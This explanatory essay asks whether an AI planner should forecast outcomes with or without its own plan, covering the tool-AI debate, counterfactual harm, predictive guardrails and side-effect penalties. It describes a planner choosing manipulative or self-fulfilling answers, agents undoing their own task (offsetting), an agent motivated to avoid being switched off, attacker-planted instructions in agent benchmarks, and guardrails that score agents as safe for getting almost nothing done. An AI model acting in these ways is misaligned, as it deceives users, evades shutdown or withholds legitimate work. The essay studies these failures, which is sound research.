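# Should an AI planner predict the world with or without its own plan?

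## What are the two forecasts a planner could make?

An AI planner is a system that proposes a course of action, such as a delivery route or a treatment for a patient, for people or other machines to carry out. To rank plans by their results, it must predict what would follow from each. To make any such prediction, the planner has to assume something about its own part in events.

The planner can predict the world in which people carry out its plan (a with-plan forecast). It can instead predict the world in which they don't (a no-plan forecast), or the world in which nobody sees its answer (an unread-answer forecast). A with-plan forecast can reveal the damage a plan would do, but scoring a planner on such forecasts means scoring it on events that its own output helped bring about. Leaving the planner's output out of the forecast removes that influence, but it also leaves out the plan's side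 effects.

### Two switches and a levee

"The world without the AI's plan" could mean a world where nobody carries out the plan or one where nobody reads the AI's answer. People probably confuse the two because they usually occur together, since a plan that nobody reads is rarely carried out. But either can happen without the other. A council can read a proposal and vote it down, or a town can think of the same plan and carry it out without having read the AI's report.

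Take an invented example. A planner advises a town on a river and proposes a levee. Its answer contains the proposal and a forecast of flood losses. Expected losses, in millions, depend on both switches:

| | Nobody reads the answer | People read the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Town does not build the levee | 12 | 15 |
| Town builds the levee | 9 | 11 |

If nobody reads the answer, the levee holds back some of the floods and losses fall from 12 to 9. If people do read it, some of them build houses and shops on the flood plain because they expect a levee. If the town then drops the project, floods reach the new property too, and losses are 15. If the town builds the levee, it protects most but not all of the new property, and losses are 11.

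The levee's measured benefit depends on which outcomes are compared. Among people who never saw the planner's answer, the levee saves 3 million. Among people who read it, the levee saves 4 million, because more property now stands behind it. The saving is only 1 million if a town that never heard from the planner (12 million) is compared with a town that heard and obeyed (11 million). A careless analyst could also take the no-plan figure from the world with readers (15 million) and the with-plan figure from a model without readers (9 million), and report a benefit of 6 million, but nobody in the town faces a choice between those two outcomes.

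The other three differences each answer a sensible question. A council that has published the report and must now vote on the levee needs the difference of 4 million. A council that is still deciding whether to consult the planner, and is sure it would follow the advice, needs the difference of 1 million. An engineer who wants to know what the levee does in a town whose residents have not reacted to any report needs the difference of 3 million. The choice of difference can change the decision. If the levee costs 2 million, it is worth building by the engineer's figure, but a council that consults the planner and follows its advice ends up 1 million worse off than if it had never asked.

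The table also shows why an unread-answer forecast is a different thing from a no-plan forecast. If the town reads the report and votes no, the no-plan forecast is 15. If nobody reads the report and therefore nobody builds, the unread-answer forecast is 12. (The counterfactual oracle, a question-answering AI that earns reward only for answers nobody read, is a device for getting the 12.)

The baseline is the course of events with which one compares a plan's outcome. The four savings differ mostly because they use different baselines, since 12 and 15 could each reasonably count as "what happens otherwise".

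All four totals describe interventions. An intervention sets x from outside, and is written do(x) in causal inference to distinguish it from learning that x happened. Towns tend to build levees on dangerous rivers, so learning that an unknown town has a levee should raise one's estimate of its flood losses, while giving a town a levee should lower its losses. With L for losses, B for building (1 or 0) and R for reading (1 or 0), the total for a levee built with readers is E[L | do(B = 1, R = 1)] = 11. The other three totals are written the same way.

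Training or rewarding a forecaster also requires a way to score its forecasts. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best by reporting its true expectation. Squared error is such a rule for the levee. A forecaster who reports f receives a penalty of (f − L)², and the expected penalty is Var(L) + (f − E[L])², which is smallest at f = E[L]. This result depends on the forecaster being unable to affect the outcome. Once readers act on f, both the variance and the mean of L can change with f, and the honest report may no longer minimize the expected penalty.

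### Karnofsky's tool AI

The question of what a planner's forecast should assume came up in an older argument about whether an AI that only gives advice would be safer than one that acts. In May and June 2011, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the programmer Jaan Tallinn discussed the work of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In their emails, which they later published (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), they kept returning to a system that Karnofsky modelled on Google Maps. It would tell its user how to reach a goal and then stop, much as Google Maps gives directions but doesn't drive the car.

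Karnofsky wrote the idea out as a few lines of pseudocode, which run as follows:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score.
2. For each action on a fixed list, call `prediction_function($action, $data)`, which returns the outcome of that action.
3. Score the outcome, and keep the action if it beats the best one so far.
4. When the list runs out, call `report()` on the winner.

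No line of code executes the winning action. The report breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and assumptions, and people decide what to do with it.

Karnofsky described `prediction_function` as the human way of getting from data to predictions, running on better hardware. He thought it was the only function in the program that really had to exceed what people and computers could already do. It takes a candidate action and a fixed body of data as inputs. He argued that to consider several courses of action, a computer must be able to estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, as people do, and he could not see how this would risk direct interference in the world.

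Tallinn thought Karnofsky had hidden every potential problem in this function, and that it would be very hard to show that the function had no side effects. He listed manipulative answers as one possible side effect, and had suggested earlier that an oracle might have an implicit goal of maximising the probability that its answer is true. He also pointed out that anyone could wrap the predictor in a trivial "master" program that queries it for the best next move and then makes that move. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work and that the system would be dangerous in greedy or malicious hands, but he believed it would be safe with a well-meaning user.

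The argument reached a wider audience a year later, when Karnofsky published his criticisms of the Institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). A discussion thread, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), reprints the relevant criticism, which contrasts a "tool" with an "agent". Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given existing data. The agent then executes that action, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. Karnofsky argues that neither of the tool's two steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so it is a category error to say the tool wants something, and there is no reason to expect deception when it displays its results.

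### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that part of the danger lies in how a planner presents its plan. In his view, "describe the consequences to the user" sounds harmless only until somebody tries to specify it. People cannot follow a superhuman plan unaided. Deep Blue, the chess computer, could justify a move only with a search tree of billions of lines of play, and if a planner proposes a DNA sequence to cure cancer, its users cannot check that the resulting protein folds as promised. If the plan must be understandable, the program has to model the user, predict how well the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. The explanation is then itself an action that the program selects for its effect on the user.

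Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a case adapted from a commenter. A sick person asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the planner answers that death is near and unavoidable. The person despairs and dies by suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast correct. Later writers call such a forecast a fixed point, because it remains correct after the person hears it and acts on it. If the planner is instead scored on how well things turn out for the user, it may say something false because believing it would lead the user to an outcome that scores well. Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure of this kind was certain.

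As written, Karnofsky's program seems to avoid the problem in the case of the sick person, because it scores actions rather than reports and runs `report()` only after the scoring is over. But this depends on whether `prediction_function` assumes that people have read the report, which neither of the two inputs specifies. If it assumes they have, the report's effects count towards each action's score, and the loop will favour plans whose announcement happens to have useful effects. If it assumes they haven't, the loop won't select plans for the effects of announcing them, but its forecasts will also leave out how readers react. It would then report a loss of 9 million for the levee, and the town would go on to lose 11 million.

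In the comments under the *Reply*, Karnofsky tried a more formal version. He started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent, and proposed a program that would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form, and answer questions such as "What will be its effect on ___?" The program would contain no procedure for implementing anything, and fixed algorithms with no utility function would do the printing and answering. People would examine the output, adjust the program until the policy looked safe and desirable, and then implement the policy by other means. This closes one of the gaps Yudkowsky had pointed out, at least by stipulation, because nothing in the program chooses words for their effect.

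Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could honour the stipulation. AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, and its internal programs may represent the world in any terms, so it isn't obvious how to extract a policy's effect on, say, a town. He thought it might be possible, but at least hard, to get an alien planning algorithm to tell people what to do without reasoning about which statements they would misunderstand. He also observed that people who ask about a plan's effects mean the effects they care about. If one of two ways to rescue a grandmother from a burning house would destroy her music collection, a planner that doesn't know the music matters may leave out that loss when it describes the plan, and a planner that tried to list every consequence of every action would never finish.

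Karnofsky replied that ordinary software handles both difficulties. Google Maps works from limited inputs and computes in ways that no user could follow, yet it makes good predictions about real roads and shows them on a map. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was far too weak to support a conclusion about systems as complex as a human brain. He mentioned the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a blend of 107 algorithms whose film recommendations are much harder to explain. They did not resolve the disagreement. Karnofsky accepted that advanced AI might need a very different approach from normal software, but he still wanted specifics and asked for examples of existing algorithms for which the tool approach had failed.

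Neither man spelled out which world `prediction_function` should describe, but a commenter in the *Objection 2* thread set out the possibilities in the notation of interventions. The function might compute what follows from do(humans implement the action) or from do(this computation outputs the action). It might also infer the state of the world from the fact that humans eventually took the action, which is learning rather than intervening. The commenter thought these questions remain when moving from an agent to a tool.

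In the levee example, the planner forecasts losses of 11 under do(humans implement the levee), with readers. Under do(the computation outputs the levee), with the same readers, it must also predict whether the town will build the levee. If p is the chance that it does, expected losses are 11p + 15(1 − p), which is 13 when p is one half. That is worse than the 12 the town would expect if the planner had printed a blank page. Publishing the proposal reduces expected losses only if p is above three quarters. The first forecast leaves out this condition because it assumes the levee is built.

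## Which harms does each forecast show or hide?

The levee totals add everyone's losses together, which conceals who bears them. Suppose they cover a village downstream as well as the town. A levee that keeps the river out of the town sends more water on to the village. If nobody reads the planner's answer, expected losses, in millions, divide as follows:

| | Town | Village | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
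| No levee | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Levee | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The levee saves the town 7 million and costs the village 4 million. To see both effects, a council needs both rows, split by place. With less than that, it will miss some harms and misjudge others:

| Harm | With-plan forecast alone | No-plan forecast alone | What measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect of the plan | Shows the damage but not its cause | Hides it | Both forecasts |
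| Harm from leaving things alone | Hides it | Shows the damage, but not whether the plan would prevent it | Both forecasts |
| Harm shifted from one group to another | Shows who ends up badly off, but not who lost by the plan | Hides it | Both forecasts, group by group |
| Harm that would have happened anyway | Mixes it with harm the plan causes | Mixes it with harm the plan would prevent | Both forecasts |
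| Harm from publishing the plan | Includes it if people read the answer, but doesn't separate it | Same | Forecasts with and without readers |

The village's extra loss is a side effect of the levee. A no-plan forecast puts the village's losses at 2 million and leaves out the 4 million that the levee adds. A with-plan forecast puts them at 6 million, which warns of the full loss but doesn't show how much of it the levee causes. With that figure alone, the village could blame the levee for all 6 million, and the town could claim that the village always floods that badly. Both would be wrong, because the village would lose 2 million without the levee.

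The opposite mistake is to overlook the harm of doing nothing. Suppose a town is considering a levee, and the with-plan forecast shows 3 million in damage even with the levee built. A council that rejects every plan with damage in its forecast would reject the levee, and the town would lose 10 million instead.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a program that makes a similar mistake. Alice has invested $80, and her return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds a certain $10 to her return. An assistant that maximises the expected return minus a penalty for variance never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty. If the penalty is more than slight, it shrinks or cancels the investment. The trade could only help Alice, but it leaves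 the variance from the market unchanged, and the assistant's objective penalises that variance as if the assistant had caused it.

A comparison of totals avoids both mistakes but hides the transfer. It correctly shows that the levee saves 3 million overall, and omits that the village loses 4 million while the town saves 7 million. A council may care about how harm is spread as well as how large it is. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, imagine two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. Most people would judge the policies very differently if one harmed people at random and the other harmed only members of a poor minority. They would also distinguish a policy that is certain to harm one particular person from one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm, although the expected harm is equal. A planner that forecasts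 only totals can't show its users these differences.

People often skip the no-plan forecast and compare the situation after a plan with the situation before it. Suppose the town and village together lost 8 million last year, which was fairly dry. This year they build the levee and lose 9 million, but they would have lost 12 million without it. Comparing the two years would wrongly suggest that the levee increased losses by 1 million. If last year had been unusually wet, the same method would credit the levee with reducing losses even if it did nothing.

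Harm from publishing the plan doesn't appear in any comparison of levee with no levee, because it depends on whether people read the answer. A no-plan forecast that assumes readers includes the damage to the new houses on the flood plain, but the total looks like a fact about the river. An unread-answer forecast leaves that damage out. Only the gap between them, 3 million if the town doesn't build, measures what the announcement did. (An accurate medical forecast can do damage in a similar way when doctors act on it.)

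### Counterfactual harm

Splitting the losses by place shows that the town gains at the village's expense, but some people within each place may also gain at their neighbors' expense. The town saves 7 million overall, yet a few of its streets could flood worse than before because the levee traps rainwater. Even if the losses are split by person, a complete pair of forecasts may not show who was harmed.

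Richens and colleagues show this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%. If Treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who wouldn't, 100 patients divide like this:

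| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have lived untreated, and live | 50 | 40 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died untreated, but live | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |

For either treatment, the forecast is 80 survivors with the plan and 50 without it. Neither forecast shows that Treatment 2 kills ten people who would have been well without it. Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

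Their definition of harm captures the difference. It starts from a common account in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if the person would have been better off had nobody performed it. They compare the action a with a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. Let x stand for circumstances that the action can't affect, y for the outcome, y* for an outcome under the default action, and U for the person's utility. The harm is

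h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over all y*. The formula takes what somebody did and what happened, asks how the person would have fared under the default action, and counts only the amount by which they would have fared better. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Because of the max, a gain in one case can't cancel a loss in another. To find the expected harm of an action in advance, one averages h over the outcomes the action might have. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1.

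Harm and benefit together account for the whole difference in expected utility:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[benefit] − E[harm].

Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so both have a net gain of 0.3. If the town and the village each count as one person, the levee has a benefit of 7 and a harm of 4, for a net gain of 3. A planner that maximises expected utility considers only the net gain, so it will accept any amount of extra harm that comes with an equal amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the harm from the net gain, where λ measures how averse the user is to harm. The levee then scores 3 − 4λ relative to doing nothing, so the planner should reject it if λ exceeds three quarters.

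They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and does less expected harm. They also prove that, for almost any utility function that depends on outcomes, the effects of the available actions could change so that maximising expected utility permits a strictly harmful choice. But an action that maximises expected utility can be strictly harmful only if another action ties with it, as the two treatments do, so a rule that breaks ties in favour of the less harmful action would prevent this.

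A second, broader theorem covers every objective that a program can compute from actions and outcomes alone, including scores learned from human feedback. Developers could penalize deaths after Treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after Treatment 1, and the program would choose well as long as the treatments' effects stayed the same. But for any such penalty scheme, some change in those effects would lead the program to choose needless harm, even if the developers retrained it under the new conditions. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a change is in practice.

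An example with a real drug suggests that avoiding harm can require only a small loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues took an existing statistical model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, and measured harm relative to a dose of zero. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ, the weight on harm, set to 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. In the model, the lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by 2%. Nobody has tested the lower dose on patients for this purpose.

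To use the definition, a planner must know things that no trial can observe directly, because no patient is both treated and untreated. If 80 in 100 patients survive with Treatment 2 and 50 in 100 survive without it, the treatment could kill anywhere from 0 to 20 patients in 100 who would otherwise have lived. Arriving at 10 requires a model of how the treatment works and whom it works on. A planner that reports counterfactual harm therefore adds an assumption to its two forecasts, and its users need to know what it is.

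Statisticians disagree about whether such a figure should guide treatment. According to Beckers and colleagues, Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard rule of treating if the average effect is positive. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl would give more weight to the patients a treatment kills than to those it saves. The two treatments tie under the standard rule, but Treatment 1 is always better under the weighted rule, and Treatment 2 becomes worse than no treatment if a death it causes counts more than four times as much as a life it saves.

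### Pre-emption and omission

Philosophers have found cases in which comparing what happens with and without an action seems to give the wrong answer about harm. In cases of pre-emption, one cause produces a result that another would otherwise have produced. For example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob ends up without clubs either way, so by this comparison Alice did him no harm.

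*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a case closer to planning. A military drone finds two camps, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone mistakes the refugee camp for the rebel camp and bombs it. The refugees would have died anyway, so the with-plan and no-plan forecasts of refugee deaths are the same, but it would be strange to conclude that the drone did not harm them.

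Richens and colleagues reply by measuring harm along only some of the routes from action to outcome. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, and it also stops Eve from stealing. To measure the direct harm, they imagine that Alice doesn't steal and that Eve, as in the actual world, doesn't either. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice's theft counts as a harm. Beckers and colleagues reach the same verdict using Joseph Halpern's definition of causation, in which an event can cause an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it, with certain other facts held fixed. Both replies use a third scenario, in which nobody robs Bob. A planner that makes only with-plan and no-plan forecasts will never describe this scenario, because Alice robs Bob in one forecast and Eve robs him in the other.

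Beckers and colleagues object that the first reply gives no rule for choosing which routes to count, so an analyst could pick the routes that lead to the verdict they want.

The choice of alternatives raises a similar problem. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is on course to hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a fence without warning the driver, Bob, and injures him. If the only alternative was the worse collision with the vehicle, the car harmed Bob, but the harm was excusable. Bob says he would have avoided both collisions if the car had warned him. If a warning counts as an alternative, the harm is no longer excusable. A no-plan forecast also depends on which alternative is chosen, because people might do several different things if the plan isn't carried out.

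Omission raises a different problem. If Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, he is worse off than he might have been, but few people would say that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues answer that the default action here is to give nothing, so keeping the clubs does no harm. If Alice were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand the clubs over, and keeping them would harm him. Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead. On their account, an action harms someone only if it causes an outcome that is both below that level and worse than one another action could have led to.

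They prefer a level to a default action for two reasons. First, suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero by definition, because the doctor took the default action. Second, if the default is to treat nobody, then a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Minimising harm would then mean treating nobody rather than giving Treatment 2, even though Treatment 2 saves 30 more patients in every 100.

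Beckers and colleagues set the default level at being cured and compare each treatment with all the alternatives. Treatment 2 harms 20% of patients, because it kills them. Treatment 1 harms 16%, the patients who die after it and whom Treatment 2 would have saved. If the treatments work independently of each other, as they assume, the method implies that treating nobody harms 46%. So doing nothing can count as harmful under their account. But a doctor who gives Treatment 1 also counts as causing harm by not choosing a treatment that kills one patient in five, and some readers will find that as odd as the result it replaces.

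Richens and colleagues answer that some harmless actions count as harmful under the rival definition, and that it can be computed only in small models with few possible values. It wouldn't work for their drug doses, which vary continuously. Beckers and colleagues accept that the computation is intractable in the worst case but expect most practical models to be small. The causal model doesn't determine the default for either side, so someone has to choose that baseline by deciding what Bob or the patient was entitled to expect.

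### Effects nobody asked about

All of these comparisons start from a list of outcomes, such as money lost or patients alive. If the levee also destroys the village's fishery, but nobody put fish on the list, both forecasts leave the fishery out, and subtracting one from the other gives an effect of zero on it. Neither a more accurate forecast of the listed outcomes nor a better baseline would fix this.

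Yudkowsky's burning house, in which the planner omits a grandmother's music collection, is a case of this kind. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, argued that such an omission could decide which plan people choose. A powerful planner's best plan would usually look like a long series of steps, such as funding one laboratory and writing to one politician, rather than "cure all diseases" or "kill everyone". Nobody could see the point of the steps, so people would have to judge the plan by the planner's summary. If the rules for a good summary left out something that matters, such as human autonomy, a plan that sacrificed autonomy would look as good as one that protected it.

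Armstrong also explained why people couldn't easily fix the rules by comparing summaries. To tell which of two summaries is better, they would need to know what the plans do, and they are relying on the summaries to find that out. They could practise on toy problems and make spot checks, but he thought this offered little security for plans that affect everyone. A commenter replied that Armstrong had assumed a planner whose reasoning is completely opaque, whereas Karnofsky seemed to mean one whose steps people could inspect.

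Language models have weakened Yudkowsky's example, since they can easily identify music collections as something people value. A planner built on one could add to the list, without being asked, many effects that people would recognise once somebody mentioned them. This helps less if an effect is hard to foresee, or if a user has to choose among thousands of small effects of a new tax.

### Agents that predict before they act

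Several research groups have built AI agents that predict the effects of an action before taking it. The prediction usually comes from a "world model", which in this work is a language model that another program prompts to predict what a proposed action would lead to.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for agents that operate a computer. In one example, an agent deletes log files to tidy up a system, which looks harmless until somebody needs the logs for an audit. Before each action, SafePred predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, and lists the safety policies that the action would violate. If the risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose a different action.

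They tested it with GPT-4o as the agent on two sets of tasks. In OS-Harm, the agent does office and programming work and may cause damage through its own mistakes or through instructions that an attacker has planted. WASP tests only planted instructions, on websites. The measure was the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the safety policies:

| | OS-Harm | WASP |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 87.0% | 54.8% |
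| Agent reads the policies | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| HarmonyGuard (checks actions without forecasting) | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 97.6% |

Most of the improvement on WASP came from giving the agent the policies. SafePred beats HarmonyGuard, the closest system without forecasts, by 6 points on OS-Harm and about 5 on WASP. Forecasting should matter most for delayed harm. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, compliance was 93.2% both with no safeguard and with HarmonyGuard, and 100% with SafePred. It fell to about 93% when Chen and colleagues removed SafePred's long-term prediction. The percentages fit a set of 44 tasks, which would make the gain three tasks. SafePred scores risk only against a list of policies, which includes a general rule against drifting from the user's goal. A side effect that breaks none of these policies adds nothing to the score.

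A later experiment varied how much say the prediction had. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, ran four models as agents under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no predictor. In the second, it could consult one if it chose to. In the third, a program checked each eligible action and blocked those with a bad forecast until the agent revised them. On digital office work, the scores out of 100 for keeping to the rules on tools, resources and information were:

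| | No prediction | Optional | Enforced | Task completion, none → enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 |

Enforced prediction raised the safety score of every model, while optional prediction raised it for two models and lowered it for two. On simulated household tasks, enforced prediction raised the share of runs confirmed to be both successful and safe from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini, but lowered it by 0.6 to 7.1 points for the other three models. Some of these changes may be noise, since GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the optional predictor on these tasks and its share still fell from 27.5% to 22.0%.

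In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, enforced prediction also used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) on office work and three times as many on household tasks. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) had warned in *DreamGuard* that asking a language model to look ahead can make every action require a lot of computation.

The forecasts were weak at predicting delayed harm. Zhao and colleagues had seven models predict, from recorded runs, whether a given later step would be risky. Several models missed many more of the risky steps when they had to look beyond the next action. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because most steps are safe and a model can score well by predicting safety.

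Zhao and colleagues then replaced the forecasts with faulty ones to test whether the agents used the forecasts' content. Replacing the real explanation with irrelevant text raised Qwen's safety score on the office tasks by a further 3.5 points and lowered its task completion by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts completely, the safety score reached 90.1, higher than with correct forecasts, and task completion fell to 13.7. At least part of the safety gain therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent, whatever the forecast contains.

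Both systems forecast only what follows if the agent takes the proposed action, so neither counts blocking an action as a risk. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules and gets a high safety score. Similarly, a hospital that treats nobody would be counted as harmless if harm were measured against a default of no treatment.

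## What would the world be like without the plan?

Before a planner can forecast the world without its plan, someone has to decide what would happen in place of the plan. Suppose a planner tells the operators of a dam each week how much water to release. The lake was 40 metres deep when the planner started ten weeks ago. The river adds 2 metres a week and the operators have released 1 metre a week on the planner's advice, so the lake is now 50 metres deep. This week the planner proposes releasing 3 metres, which would leave the lake at 49 metres.

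| World without the plan | Depth at the end of the week | Apparent effect of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stays as it was when the planner started | 40 | +9 |
| The operators have released nothing since the planner started | 62 | −13 |
| The operators release nothing this week | 52 | −3 |
| The operators follow their own rule and release 2 metres | 50 | −1 |

The same release raises the lake by 9 metres or lowers it by up to 13, depending on the baseline. The operators probably care most about the last row, because they would use their own rule if they ignored the planner. Research on side effects has mostly compared the other three baselines.

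### Relative reachability

That research comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a program (an agent) by rewarding it for what it does. If the reward covers only crossing a room quickly, the agent may learn to walk through a vase. Designers can't list every kind of damage in advance, so researchers have tried subtracting a general penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

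r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β is the weight on that distance. With a suitable β, the agent will walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a few steps. It will still break eggs for an omelette, because it can't earn the reward any other way.

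One candidate for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But this measure reaches its maximum at the first irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ max{0, R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s)},

where the sum runs over every state s in the set S of possible states. R(x; s) is the largest expected value of γ^N that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to s and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, R is just the best available chance of ever reaching s.

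The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all the states the world could be in. A state's loss is how much harder it is to reach than it would have been from the baseline, or zero if it has become easier to reach. Suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and the agent makes six of them permanently unreachable. With γ = 1, the penalty is 0.6.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in grid worlds, small simulations where an agent moves one square at a time. In one of them, a box blocks the way to a goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it to a place where the agent can still move it. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either push, so the penalty for being unable to return is the same for both. With that penalty, the agent took the short route under every baseline,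 but with relative reachability it took the longer one.

### Interference and offsetting

A second grid world shows a problem with using the starting state as the baseline. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent earns its reward by walking to a goal square, which it can reach just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the customer has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state with the sushi intact, and this counts as damage relative to the starting state. So the agent took the sushi off the belt. Stopping changes that the agent did not cause is called interference.

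Scores in these tests ranged from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best possible. On the sushi test, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, and one penalised using relative reachability and the starting-state baseline scored 0. Switching to a baseline in which the agent does nothing raised the score to nearly 1, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too.

A baseline of doing nothing from the start causes a different problem. In a third grid world, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to be broken. This behavior, in which an agent undoes the good its own task did, is called offsetting. Relative reachability produced it when γ was 0.99,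 because saving the vase meant that states with a broken vase took longer to reach. When γ was 1, there was no penalty to offset because those states could still be reached.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed the stepwise inaction baseline to remove the reason for offsetting. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent has already done. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, and from then on the baseline contains an intact vase. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of this baseline that passed both the sushi and the vase tests.

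The failures in these tests are better evidence than the successes. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a measure the agent could not see. A penalty scored 0 if none of the eight values worked, and near 1 if at least one did. A designer who didn't already know the right behaviour might not find that value. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, which a planner for a real river would not have.

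### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline can miss harm that takes time to appear. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. One step later the vase is still intact and the agent could still retrieve it, so little seems to have changed. When the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at the previous step, because it was already on the belt, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

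The remedy is to predict forward from both branches. One forecast starts just after the agent's action, the other starts from the state in which the agent did nothing instead, and both assume that the agent does nothing from then on. The vase breaks in the first forecast and survives in the second, so the agent pays when it puts the vase on the belt. In the formula, the reachability of each state s becomes an average along the forecast,

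(1 − γ) Σ γ^k R(s_{t+k}; s),

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and nearer steps count for more. Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single later step, which is simpler but misses anything that happens after it.

But even this isn't enough. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door, because the forecast assumes that it does nothing afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. If the penalty also counts improvements as deviations, closing the door adds to the penalty, because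 it saves a vase that would otherwise break.

Each of the three baselines therefore fails one of these cases:

| Baseline | Leaves the customer's sushi alone | Leaves the rescued vase off the belt | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doing nothing from the start | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doing nothing from this step | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent can undo its own action by closing the door or putting the vase back. People want it to close the door because an open door was only a means of getting to the shop, but they object to it putting the vase back because saving the vase was the whole task. The baseline alone doesn't capture this difference. Krakovna and colleagues suggested measuring from the start and relying on the task reward for the rest. That reward would be given for every step at which the vase is intact, rather than once for moving it.

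Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raised three objections. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting might also lead the agent to ignore side effects that occur after the task is done. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes also has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggested using a causal model to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, then forbidding the agent from undoing those consequences while leaving it free to undo others. They had no general version of this approach for tasks without a single goal.

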